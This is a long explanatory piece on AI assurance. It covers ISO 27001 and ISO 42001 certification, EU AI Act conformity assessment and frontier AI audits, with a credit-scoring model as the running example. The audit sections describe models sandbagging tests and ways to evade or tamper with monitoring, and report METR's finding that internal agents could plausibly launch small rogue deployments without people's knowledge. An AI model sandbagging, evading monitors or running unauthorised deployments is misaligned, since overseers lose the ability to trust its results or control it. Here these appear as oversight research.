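Certifiers discuss the scope with the client before the audit, and their report must include a conclusion on whether the scope is appropriate. They can object if the bank leaves out the weakest part of a process to hide it. A narrow scope can also be sensible. A bank that wants to reassure its data suppliers may do better with a thorough audit of its lending systems than with a much less thorough one of everything it does.

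But a scope that is appropriate for the bank can be useless to a particular reader. The call centre certificate may suit a company that outsources card enquiries to the bank. Readers have to compare the scope with the service or data they care about, and may also need the Statement of Applicability to see which controls the bank left out. The full audit report would be more informative, but the certification body owns it and normally gives it only to the bank.

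### What the audit would cover around the scoring model

If the bank chooses the second scope, an auditor could begin by asking why each person who can read the training data needs access to it. One may be a data scientist who has since moved to marketing and no longer needs it. ANSI also lists controls on access to source code, the masking of sensitive data, and the separation of development and test systems from live ones. The auditor might ask who can change the model's code, whether developers work with applicants' real names, and whether a developer could accidentally run an experiment on live applications.

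Another control covers changes to systems. The auditor could pick version 4 of the scoring model and ask to see who approved its release. If the bank's change procedure requires the validators' sign-off, the auditor may notice releases that went live before the validators had signed off. The auditor would treat such a release as a failure to follow the procedure, and would not ask whether the validators were right to approve the model.

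The bank buys payment histories from a credit bureau and stores its loan records with a cloud company. The auditor would look at what security the contracts require of these suppliers and how the bank checks that they comply. To see how the bank handles incidents, the auditor might take a real case, such as an employee who emailed a spreadsheet of 2,000 applicants to the wrong address. The records should show when the employee reported it, who judged how serious it was, what the bank did and what it changed afterwards.

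In an ISO 27001 audit, "integrity" refers to the bank's information, not the accuracy of the model's decisions. If a software update causes missing incomes to be recorded as zero, the information has lost integrity, and the auditor could ask why nobody caught the fault in testing. But if the model wrongly refuses thousands of people in new jobs while using correct, complete and well-protected data, the problem is outside the audit.

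The auditor could therefore finish the work without learning how well the model predicts defaults. The auditor also would not ask whether the model treats women and men equally well, or whether the bank should use a score at all to decide who gets a mortgage. ISO 27001 is a security standard, so it is reasonable for the audit to leave these questions out.

The auditors consider whether the management system enables the bank to meet the laws and contracts that apply to it. But IAS notes that a certification audit is not a legal compliance audit, so the certificate is not a finding that the bank has obeyed data protection law.

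### What ISO 42001 adds

ISO and IEC published ISO 42001 in December 2023 for organisations that develop, provide or use AI. The Bureau of Indian Standards reproduces the full text in its identical edition, *IS/ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2024). European standards bodies adopted ISO/IEC (2023) unchanged in March 2026, but an ISO 42001 certificate does not establish compliance with the EU AI Act.

ISO 42001 uses the same clause numbers and much of the same wording as ISO 27001. The bank again defines a scope, assesses and treats risks, writes a Statement of Applicability, audits itself, has top management review the results and corrects failures. The certification cycle is also the same, and Sigman notes that an organisation can schedule both audits together. The bank doesn't need an ISO 27001 certificate to get one for ISO 42001.

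The first change is that the bank needs an AI policy and AI objectives, which must be measurable where practicable. The standard's guidance suggests objectives such as fairness, transparency and safety. It also mentions people who check an AI system's outputs and have the authority to override them. The bank already requires a loan officer to review every refusal, so it could make this an objective and measure each month how often officers do it. An ISO 42001 auditor could then examine those figures and the records behind them, which an ISO 27001 auditor would normally have no reason to do.

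The risk assessment is also broader, covering consequences for individuals and societies as well as for the bank. *Auditing ISO 42001* (Jones, 2026), a guide from the consultancy URM, calls this a fundamental shift because the organisation has to consider everyone the system may affect, including people who never use it. For the scoring model, that could include a refused applicant's partner, who had hoped to live in the house too. A bank that follows SR 26-2 could leave this harm out of its model risk policy, but would have to consider it under ISO 42001.

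The largest addition is the AI system impact assessment. The bank must examine how the system's intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect people. It must record the result, consider it in the risk assessment, and repeat the impact assessment at planned intervals and when it proposes significant changes. Under the guidance in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, organisations should consider effects on people's legal position and life opportunities, such as whether an AI system could prevent or improve access to loans.

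Suppose the bank's assessment finds that the model gives low scores to people who recently moved to the country, because they have short payment histories. The bank might have loan officers consider other evidence for these applicants, such as rent payments. Or it might accept the risk, if it can justify this under its own criteria. The standard requires the bank to examine the effect and decide what to do, but doesn't specify what the decision should be.

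A separate standard, ISO/IEC 42005 (ISO/IEC, 2025), gives guidance on these assessments, but organisations seeking certification don't have to follow it. According to Jones, auditors are likely to check that the organisation has a process, that it carries out and keeps the assessments, and that a sample of them follows the process. Jones doesn't expect auditors to review any assessment in full technical detail. A thorough assessment with a mistaken conclusion could therefore pass, although an auditor should notice if the bank hasn't updated its assessment since it started using the model for mortgages.

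### Controls over the life of an AI system

ISO 42001 has its own list of 38 controls, and as with ISO 27001, an organisation can leave some out if it justifies the omission. Many of the controls cover an AI system's life from first specification to use. Before the developers build version 5 of the scoring model, for example, the bank would document what the new version must do. It would record the source and quality of the training data and how the developers prepared them. It would also define the tests and the conditions for release. After launch, it would monitor the model and log its use.

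Much of this resembles the work of the bank's validators, and the bank can use their reports as evidence. An ISO 42001 auditor would check that the bank had planned the tests, carried them out and acted on the results. The validators would still have to judge whether the tests were the right ones.

One control requires the bank to ensure that people use an AI system as intended. An auditor who compares the system's documented purpose with its logs could discover that the lending department also uses the score to set credit card limits. Another requires a way for people outside the bank to report harm. Refused applicants who believe the model treated them unfairly should have somewhere to complain, and the auditor can check what happened to the complaints.

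ISO 42001 is less strict than ISO 27001 about what management reviews must cover. Under ISO 27001, top management must consider risk assessment results and progress on treating the risks when it reviews the system. Jones points out that ISO 42001 leaves these items out of the review. Auditors may still look for them, but Jones expects that they would at most suggest an improvement if the items were missing. However, ISO 42001 explicitly requires the organisation to monitor whether its controls work. ISO 27001 has no such specific rule, though its auditors have tended to expect this monitoring.

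### Error rates that the bank sets for itself

The guidance in ISO 42001 tells organisations to define acceptable error rates but doesn't supply any. One of its examples is the F1 score, which combines two measures of how well a model identifies something. Suppose the developers test the scoring model on 1,000 past loans, of which 50 ended in default. The model marks 100 loans as likely defaults, and 30 of these really did default. Its precision, the share of marked loans that defaulted, is 30/100 = 0.30. Its recall, the share of defaults that it marked, is 30/50 = 0.60. The F1 score is:

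2 × 0.30 × 0.60 / (0.30 + 0.60) = 0.40

If the bank has set a minimum of 0.35, the model passes. Another bank with an identical model and a minimum of 0.50 would have to improve the model, reconsider its use or find another way to manage the shortfall. Both banks could hold an ISO 42001 certificate, and a reader could not learn either bank's minimum or either model's score from the certificates alone.

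Supporters of certification can answer that no single figure would suit both a credit model and a system that looks for tumours. If the bank follows the guidance in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, it should also choose its figure only after considering experts' recommendations, what the people concerned expect, and how well the work was done without AI. If loan officers used to achieve an F1 score of 0.45 on similar loans, the auditor could ask why the bank accepts 0.35.

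This is a good reason for the standard to leave the number open, but it doesn't justify treating the certificate as evidence of that number. Jones writes that certification provides confidence that AI can do what it is supposed to do and that the organisation has minimised unintentional bias. That confidence is indirect, because it depends on the bank having chosen sensible criteria and tested the model properly, and the auditors will have looked at only part of that work. A reader who needs to know how accurate the model is will need the validation report.

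### Who may certify an AI management system

An experienced information security auditor may not notice that developers tested a model on the same loans they used to train it. The general rules in ISO/IEC 17021-1 allow certification bodies to use technical experts, but these experts can't act as auditors, and their time doesn't count towards the required length of the audit. The certification body therefore also needs auditors who understand AI well enough to know what to ask.

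ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems (ISO/IEC, 2025). It covers technical competence and how auditors demonstrate their knowledge and experience. It also has rules on conflicts of interest, outside experts and remote audits. A mandatory annex on audit time limits how far a certification body can shorten its visits. ISO 27001 certifiers have a similar standard.

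*BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), from the British standards body BSI, gives the newness of the market as the reason for specific competence criteria. *New international standard sets rules for auditing AI management systems* (2025), from the Estonian standards body EVS, lists ethics, data quality, risk and transparency as areas where AI poses particular challenges. Certification bodies have to apply ISO/IEC 42006 together with ISO/IEC 17021-1.

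Accreditation bodies can use ISO/IEC 42006 to check a certification body's competence, rather than relying on its own claim to follow these rules. Sigman describes how an accreditation body watches a firm carry out an audit, reviews its methods and the competence of its auditors, and repeats the assessment every year. Firms without accreditation also issue certificates. Sigman recalls that one organisation claimed to have the first ISO 42001 certificate before ISO and IEC had published the final draft.

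The date of a certificate matters for the same reason. ISO 42001 came out about nineteen months before ISO/IEC 42006, so the firms that issued early certificates had no published international standard for the competence of AI management auditors. If the bank obtained its certificate in 2024, a pension fund that wants to rely on it could ask whether the certification body has since gained accreditation under ISO/IEC 42006, and whether its auditors have returned to the bank.

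## Conformity assessment: does the product meet the law?

Even with a good validation report and both ISO certificates, the bank could break EU law by launching a new scoring model. From 2 December 2027, the EU AI Act will require the provider of a high-risk system to show that the system meets the Act's requirements before anyone uses it. The provider must also sign a declaration that the system meets them, and is responsible for that declaration.

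Conformity assessment comes from product safety. Passengers can't test a lift's brakes before they step in, and a refund can't make up for an injury, so EU law makes the manufacturer demonstrate beforehand that the lift is safe. Since 1985, EU product laws have generally set only the essential requirements and left the technical details to European standards, as the European Commission explained in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

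Loan applicants can't inspect a scoring model either. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, argues that people often can't find out why an AI system made a decision, which makes it hard to tell whether the decision was unfair. But a wrong credit score is harder to notice than a falling lift. A creditworthy applicant with a wrong score just gets a refusal letter, and the bank doesn't notice the mistake either.

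### What the Act requires of the scoring model

The Act requires the bank to manage the model's risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights for as long as it uses the model. The bank must check the training data for gaps and biases. The system must log its own operation, come with documentation and instructions, and allow people to oversee and overrule it. It must also be accurate, robust and secure enough for its purpose.

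Much of this overlaps with validation, but under SR 26-2 the bank can treat refusing creditworthy people mainly as lost business. Under the Act, it has to consider how refusals affect those people and whether they fall more heavily on groups such as women or recent immigrants.

To check for bias against an ethnic group, the bank needs to know which applicants belong to it, but EU data protection law restricts the use of such information. The European Union's 2026 amendments restate an exception that lets a provider use sensitive data to detect and correct bias, but only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. The provider must control and document access, keep the data from other parties, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

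The Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy but sets no minimum, so the bank proposes its own figure, as it does in validation and under ISO 42001. But under the Act, the bank must state that figure in the model's instructions for use, and a public authority can challenge it.

### Which systems need an outside assessor

Article 43 of the Act determines who carries out the assessment. The table follows the European Commission's web page *Article 43*, which gives the text of the provision and a short summary.

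| System | Example | Procedure | Notified body involved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biometric system whose provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications | Software that identifies people by their faces | Internal control (Annex VI) or outside review (Annex VII) | If the provider chooses it |
| Biometric system without such standards, or whose provider has not fully applied them | The same software | Outside review (Annex VII) | Yes |
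| Any other system listed in Annex III | Credit scoring, marking exams, sorting job applications | Internal control (Annex VI) | No |
| Product under an existing safety law, or a safety component of one | AI in a medical device | The procedure in that law, with the AI requirements added | Depends on that law |

Under internal control, the provider carries out the whole assessment itself. Under Annex VII, a notified body examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation. It can ask for the training and test data, run its own tests if the provider's are unsatisfactory, and as a last resort examine the trained model. The certificate for a biometric system lasts at most four years, and the notified body keeps auditing the quality management system during that time.

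A provider of biometric systems can avoid outside review only by applying harmonised standards in full, or the common specifications that the European Commission may issue in their place. Until either exists, every such provider needs a notified body. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, a market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place. This is a public body that normally checks products already in use.

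Manufacturers of regulated products follow the conformity assessment procedure they already use. Some sectoral laws let them skip outside review if they have applied all the relevant standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, they must also have applied standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements. The 2026 amendments removed machinery from this group of products. The Commission must instead add AI requirements to the machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

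Credit scoring falls under point 5 of Annex III, so the bank assesses its own model. The Act does not let the bank get a notified body's certificate for it. The bank could hire an outside reviewer privately, but the reviewer's report would have no special legal status.

### From technical file to registration

Suppose the bank redesigns the model and wants to launch version 5 in January 2028. The developers first compile the technical documentation, often called the technical file. They describe what the model is for, how they built it, where the data came from and how loan officers can oversee it. They also include the test results, including accuracy for particular groups of people, and a plan for monitoring the model after launch. The validators' report can supply much of the evidence, but it may not cover whether a loan officer can understand a score well enough to overrule it.

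Annex VI requires the bank to compare the file with the Act's requirements, and then with what the developers did. If the file describes an out-of-time test but the records show only a test on held-out loans from the same years, the bank has to run the missing test or correct the file. The bank must also verify that its quality management system meets Article 17 of the Act. This system is the set of policies and procedures that keep the bank's AI systems within the law, such as rules on who may change a model and who must test it afterwards.

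EU financial law already regulates banks' internal governance, and a bank that complies with those rules counts as meeting most of Article 17. It still needs the Act's own arrangements for risk management, monitoring after launch and incident reporting. This bank benefits only to the extent that its European business comes under EU financial law. Following SR 26-2 doesn't count, because it is American guidance.

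Once the bank is satisfied that the system complies, it draws up the EU declaration of conformity, which identifies the system and states that the bank alone is responsible for issuing the declaration. The bank must keep the declaration for ten years. It then adds a digital CE marking, the same mark that appears on toys and kettles sold in the EU. If a notified body has taken part in an assessment, its number follows the letters "CE". The bank's marking will have no number, so someone who knows the marking rules can tell that the bank assessed its own model.

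The bank must also register the model in a public EU database before using it. The entry includes the declaration of conformity and the instructions for use, which give the model's accuracy. An applicant in Portugal could learn more about the model from the database than from an ISO 42001 certificate.

As a deployer, the bank has a duty separate from the conformity assessment. Before first use, it must assess how the model could affect people's fundamental rights, how its staff will oversee the model and what it will do if something goes wrong. Under the 2026 amendments, it can refer to its data protection impact assessment where the two cover the same ground. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that helps enforce the Act, will provide a questionnaire.

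### Harmonised standards and the presumption of conformity

The Act's wording is general, so the bank's developers could disagree with an authority about whether they had checked the data well enough. Harmonised standards are meant to settle many such questions in advance. The Commission requests a standard, and the European standards organisations draft it. If the Commission is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows the standard then has a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities treat its system as meeting the requirements the standard covers. Providers may choose not to follow a standard, but then they have to show in some other way that their system meets those requirements.

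The first standard for the Act covers quality management. Its draft was widely known as prEN 18286, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced in July that the final version, EN 18286:2026, was out. CEN-CENELEC call it harmonised, but it creates a presumption of conformity only once the Official Journal cites it. Lumenova AI (2025), in a guide updated after publication, notes that this had not yet happened. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, records the standard as in force from 14 October 2026, but that does not establish that it has been cited, so a provider that wants the presumption should check the Official Journal.

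The law firm CMS notes that the draft defined quality in terms of legal compliance and the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights, rather than customer satisfaction. This matters for the scoring model because its immediate customer, the lending department, could be satisfied with a model that treats applicants unfairly.

EN 18286 will probably help a software company more than the bank, because quality management is where the bank already gets the most relief. The bank has more need for standards on data, accuracy and human oversight, which the Commission has also requested.

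### Why ISO 42001 is not enough

The European Commission concluded that ISO 42001 was unsuitable as a quality management standard for Article 17, even though it was already available and adopting it would have saved years of drafting. The Commission found "foundational differences" in how the standard and the Act understand risk, and in what their management systems are for.

ISO 42001 lets the bank accept a risk to applicants under its own criteria. A quality management system under the Act has the narrower purpose of ensuring that every high-risk system the organisation provides meets the legal requirements. If the scoring model gave unjustifiably low scores to recent immigrants, the bank would have to show that the remaining risk to those people's rights is acceptable, and an authority could disagree.

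The European Commission also uses a checklist to review whether harmonised standards set requirements for a product's design and properties, rather than a company's competence or resources. Most of ISO 42001 would fail that test, but any standard for a quality management system also has to set requirements for the organisation. The stronger reason for rejecting ISO 42001 is therefore its purpose. A bank that already has an ISO 42001 certificate can still use its test plans, logs and impact assessments as evidence for the technical file.

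### Who writes the standards

A presumption of conformity gives standards committees a good deal of influence over what the law means in practice. For a lift, they decide matters such as how strong a cable must be, but for a credit model they may have to consider how large a difference in error rates between men and women is tolerable. Statisticians can measure that difference but have no special authority to say how much of it society should accept. *Inclusive AI governance* (Galvagna, 2023), a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, argued that standards bodies seem to lack the expertise and legitimacy to interpret fundamental rights. The European Commission (2025) conceded that bringing such rights into a product safety law "might appear as a new challenge".

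The membership of the committee that drafts the AI standards is also disputed. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, found that 55 percent of the committee's 143 members represented companies or consultancies and 9 percent came from civil society (Euronews, 2025). The Commission cites a March 2025 survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. That survey relied on the experts' own answers, and a self-employed consultant might count as a consultancy in the first figure and as an independent in the second. Outsiders can't easily check either figure because the committee's online platform shows which national standards body appointed each expert, but not who employs them.

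Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho. Her decision of 25 November 2026, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, found no maladministration. Anjinho accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of the standards before approving them and is working to involve civil society more. But she encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies' procedures more transparent, and repeated that request publicly two days later. The Commission had argued that it must keep drafts and minutes confidential because a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it. That argument is legally consistent, but the committee has already made the important choices by the time a standard is cited. Outsiders can comment on a draft during the public enquiry, but they don't know who argued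 for what.

The process has also been slow. When Commission officials reviewed all the draft standards in February 2025, they found problems with their level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together. The Commission could write common specifications itself, but it told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to and might issue guidance to fill the gaps. In October 2026 it proposed wider reforms that would cut the average time for making a European standard from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026).

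### What continues after launch

The Act requires post-market monitoring, so the bank's duties do not end with the CE marking, and the criticism critics often make of product assessment, that it happens only once, does not apply here. Throughout the model's life, the bank must collect and analyse performance data and check that the model still meets the requirements. It can build on the monitoring it already does for SR 26-2. A stability index of 0.13 would be a reason to investigate under either regime, but under the Act the bank would also have to check whether the shift had made the model less fair to some group of applicants.

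The Commission was going to prescribe a template for monitoring plans. The 2026 amendments replace it with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. Providers get more freedom to design their own monitoring, but their duties start only three months after the deadline for the guidance.

Providers must report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority. These include deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Suppose a software update records parental leave payments as zero income, and the model then gives low scores to thousands of women. If this amounts to unlawful discrimination, the bank must report it as soon as it establishes that the model probably caused it, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. If the update had instead lowered everyone's score by the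 same amount, the bank might not have had to report it, even if the mistake was expensive.

A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. For example, the bank might write in the technical file for version 5 that it will retrain the model every March with the same inputs and tests. Retraining that follows this plan needs no new assessment. If the developers later make an unplanned change to the model so that it sets credit card limits, the bank must repeat the assessment.

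These duties answer much of the criticism, but they depend heavily on the bank's judgement. The bank initially decides whether a modification is substantial or an incident is serious. Nobody outside the bank routinely receives its monitoring results. The bank's declaration has no expiry date, whereas a biometric provider that has gone through Annex VII must renew its certificate and have its quality management system audited periodically.

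### The new dates and the models already in use

The EU changed the timetable in July 2026, shortly before most of the rules for high-risk systems were due to apply.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify where sectoral laws already give equivalent protection, so that some duties under the Act can fall away |
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for the guidance on post-market monitoring |
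| 2 December 2027 | Rules apply to systems listed in Annex III, including credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules apply to high-risk AI in regulated products |

Systems already in use by the relevant date get a further concession. If the bank launched version 4 before 2 December 2027, it can keep using it without a conformity assessment as long as it makes no significant change to the design. Lawyers could argue about whether retraining on another year of loans changes a model's design, but a redesign such as version 5 clearly would. The concession spares companies from assessing all their existing systems at once, but it also gives the bank a reason to delay replacing an old model with a better one. For systems intended for public authorities, the concession ends on 2 August 2030, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

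### The AI Office and the supply of notified bodies

The 2026 amendments give the AI Office sole responsibility for supervising certain AI systems. These include systems built on a general-purpose AI model when the same company or group developed both, and AI systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. There are exceptions where a sector has its own supervisor. The Commission is responsible for any outside assessment that systems under the AI Office need before they go on the market. National authorities still supervise the scoring model, and the bank's financial supervisor will normally check it.

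Notified bodies were slow to appear, partly because countries were late in setting up the authorities that designate them. Experienced assessors of medical devices may also know very little about training data. The amendments therefore introduce codes that specify which products, biometric systems and AI technologies each body is competent to assess. To save time, bodies that work under several product laws can apply once for designation under the AI Act, and some can use a single application for both the Act and their sectoral law.

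Existing notified bodies for regulated products may also assess high-risk AI, under certain conditions, for 18 months after the amendments enter into force. That period ends in late January 2028, about six months before the rules for those products apply. Manufacturers may have trouble finding an assessor in the second half of 2028 if many of these bodies have not obtained full designation by then.

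### General-purpose models follow different rules

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Their providers must document the models, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the riskiest models must also evaluate and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. These rules do not require a conformity assessment, a declaration of conformity or a CE marking.

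Providers can use a code of practice to show that they comply. Under the code, those with the riskiest models should also define who is responsible for managing the risks. But according to the amending law, the codes do not create a presumption of conformity. If the bank built a credit-scoring system on another company's language model, it would still have to assess the whole system itself. The bank would learn little from the model provider's adherence to the code about whether the system scored applicants fairly.

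### Should the bank assess itself?

The bank decides whether the model meets the law, even though it earns money from the model and wants to launch it on time. Its validators may be independent of the developers, but they work for the same bank. The Act requires outside assessment for some biometric systems but not for a model that can decide who gets a mortgage. Someone who sees the CE marking may well assume that an independent body has checked the model.

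EU lawmakers explained this choice in the Act's preamble. Professional certifiers had experience with product safety, but systems such as credit models pose different risks, so lawmakers limited outside assessment, at least at first. A notified body that didn't understand credit models might add months of delay and find less than the bank's own validators would. The company under assessment also pays its outside assessors, and they can fail, as one did with a French manufacturer that filled breast implants with industrial silicone.

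Defenders of self-assessment can also point to the consequences for the bank if its assessment is wrong. It has signed a declaration, and an authority can demand the technical file and the training data. Bodies that protect fundamental rights can request documents through that authority. The bank could be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking its duties as a provider. If its turnover were €2 billion, the maximum would be €60 million.

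The threat of a fine deters companies only if someone is likely to discover the breach. When a toaster is dangerous, customers complain and newspapers report it. A refused loan applicant can ask the bank to explain the model's role in the decision, but can't see that the model has wrongly refused a thousand similar people. Complaints will therefore reveal fewer faults in credit models than in toasters, so authorities will have to inspect some models without waiting for a complaint. If they do, self-assessment is a reasonable start while competent assessors are scarce, though the Act doesn't say how often they must inspect.

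The Commission can extend all or part of Annex VII to credit scoring without a new law, though Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, can object. The Commission must first consider how well internal control has worked and whether there are enough notified bodies. It will have little evidence of how well internal control works for credit scoring until authorities have inspected models that banks assessed under the new rules.

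## AI audits: do an organisation's claims and practices hold up?

The pension fund that buys the bank's mortgages still doesn't know whether loan officers reviewed last year's refusals. It can take the bank's word for it or ask someone independent to look at the records.

People who rely on AI companies are often in the fund's position, because much of the evidence about how a company controls its AI is confidential and few outsiders could interpret it. Supporters of AI audits therefore want a qualified, independent person to see the evidence, compare it with what the company has promised, and tell everyone else the result. They want that person to examine the organisation as well as the model, because a company can test a model thoroughly and still use it carelessly.

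### From internal audits to outside ones

In 2020 Inioluwa Deborah Raji, Andrew Smart and colleagues, many of them at Google, proposed a method for internal audits in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*. A company's own auditors would follow an AI system through its development in five stages, only one of which is testing. They would establish what the system was for and what could go wrong, map who was involved, collect the developers' documents, test the system, and weigh the results before release.

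An internal auditor can see almost everything but works for the company. Brundage and colleagues consider internal audit alone too dependent on the company to give outsiders credible assurance.

*Auditing large language models* (2023), by Jakob Mökander, Jonas Schuett and colleagues, divides auditing into three layers. Governance audits examine the company that develops a language model, model audits examine the model before its release, and application audits examine products that people build with it. Suppose a firm uses another company's language model to sort job applications, and the product rejects too many older applicants. An application audit could reveal the pattern, and a model audit could show whether it comes from the underlying model. A governance audit could establish whether the developer had looked for such problems and who decided to release the model.

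Brundage and colleagues drew on both ideas in January 2026 but focused the audit on the whole company. A developer may have a well-guarded public chatbot and a more capable internal model with far fewer safeguards, and an auditor who examines only the chatbot will miss the greater risk.

### Evaluation, verification and audit

Brundage and colleagues use "verification" much as ISO/IEC do, to mean checking a specific claim, such as a company's figure for the computing power it used in training. "Evaluation" covers any measurement or analysis of the properties of a model, system or organisation. A frontier AI auditor does both, verifying the developer's claims about safety and security and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards.

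An auditor needs both verification and evaluation because a company chooses its own claims. If the bank promised only that "trained staff are available to review refusals", it could easily pass verification. An auditor who also evaluated the bank's practices might find that officers overruled the model in 3 of 40,000 cases, and ask whether they were really reviewing the refusals.

Under the paper's proposal, audits of frontier developers would cover four kinds of risk. Intentional misuse includes cyberattacks, fraud and weapons development. Unintended behaviour includes an AI system permanently deleting important files. Information security covers the theft of user data or of a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone who has them run the model. Emergent social phenomena are harms that develop as people interact with AI, such as emotional dependence or encouragement to self-harm.

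The paper compares this list with the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures. The list covered every incident that involved frontier AI and did very significant harm. The paper deliberately leaves out slower changes to society, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI.

Existing rules cover these risks unevenly. According to the paper, the frontier AI laws in California and New York fully cover information security, partly cover misuse and unintended behaviour, and omit emergent social phenomena. An auditor who used only those laws as criteria would have no reason to check whether a chatbot encourages self-harm.

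Brundage and colleagues also ask auditors to look at a company through three lenses:

- Models and systems, including internal models, versions made for particular customers, and the filters and security measures around them.
- Computing hardware, including how much the company has, who can reach it and what the company uses it for.
- Governance, including who decides on releases, how the company responds to incidents and whether staff feel free to raise problems.

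An AI audit can cover hardware because training a frontier model takes a great deal of computing power. Suppose a developer's chips could have done 100 units of work in a quarter, but its records account for only 70. The auditor has a reason to ask about the other 30, since the chips may have been idle or the company may have used them to train a model it hasn't mentioned.

Governance helps the auditor decide how far to trust the other evidence, such as a safety report whose author stood to gain from a quick launch.

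### Four levels of assurance

Two auditors can both report finding no serious problem, even if one spent three weeks sending questions to a chatbot and the other spent a year inside the company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell such audits apart.

| Level | Duration | Access | What auditors can detect | What they can't detect | Estimated cost |
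|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, some internal documents, key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Part of the inner workings of key systems, sample logs, decision records, staff from several departments | Negligence, selective reporting of test results, ignored policies in the areas they examine | Problems outside the sample, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
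| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models in full, and authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment, major undisclosed training runs, material misstatements | Tampering with the monitoring tools or hardware, collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Records that reveal tampering, short-notice inspections, several independent audit teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new ways to evade checks, unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

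At AAL-1, auditors mostly believe what the company tells them. In the paper's example of a conclusion at this level, a three-week evaluation found no evidence that the system could reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. That conclusion covers one system, and a more skilled tester might still get the system to help. The paper accepts that this work would not count as an audit under the standards of some other fields, but considers it more useful to readers than a company's self-assessment.

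AAL-2 auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They rerun some of the company's tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. They also look for "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. Their interviews can reveal that a release committee exists on paper but approves everything by email.

At AAL-3, auditors may examine anything unless there is a good reason to exclude it. They watch major decisions as the company makes them, and a certificate lapses automatically when something important changes. AAL-4 borrows from arms control, where each side must assume that the other may cheat. Auditors would test hardware samples for tampering, sometimes destroying them, and whistleblowers could earn rewards for reporting secret computing. The paper suggests that such audits might one day verify an agreement on AI safety between the United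 States and China.

In January 2026 the authors considered AAL-1 achievable immediately and expected AAL-2 to become practical by the middle of the year. They thought that, with enough early investment, AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Neither level can rule out that a company is deliberately deceiving its auditors, so even a favourable AAL-2 report offers limited reassurance to a reader who suspects deception.

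### METR's pilot with four developers

In early 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI, tried out an assessment of several companies at once. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers the risks posed between 16 February and 16 March by AI agents that the companies used internally.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw chains of thought (the text a model produces as it works through a problem). The companies also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving. METR organised the exercise around companies rather than product launches so it could repeat the assessment periodically and cover models the public had never seen.

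METR then wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which of their non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote a public report on all four. METR concluded that internal agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without people's knowledge or permission, but could not have made these deployments highly robust against attempts to stop them.

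The companies had no right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response to their comments. This gave METR more independence than earlier arrangements, under which companies could review and approve certain reports.

Other terms gave the companies more protection. A company could leave the pilot silently at any time before it approved the use of its information, so readers would not have known if a fifth developer had joined, disliked its private report and left. Companies could also redact or anonymise their non-public information, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions.

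METR acknowledged that, because it needed good relations with the companies, it left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. A pension fund choosing between two AI suppliers would therefore have learned something about the industry but very little about which supplier was safer. METR stood by its conclusions but did not present the pilot as robust accountability.

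### A closer look at one developer

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff worked at Anthropic on the narrower question of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and examined internal data on test results, computing power, headcount and AI use.

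METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) led with the doubling, but an insurer or regulator would also need the range.

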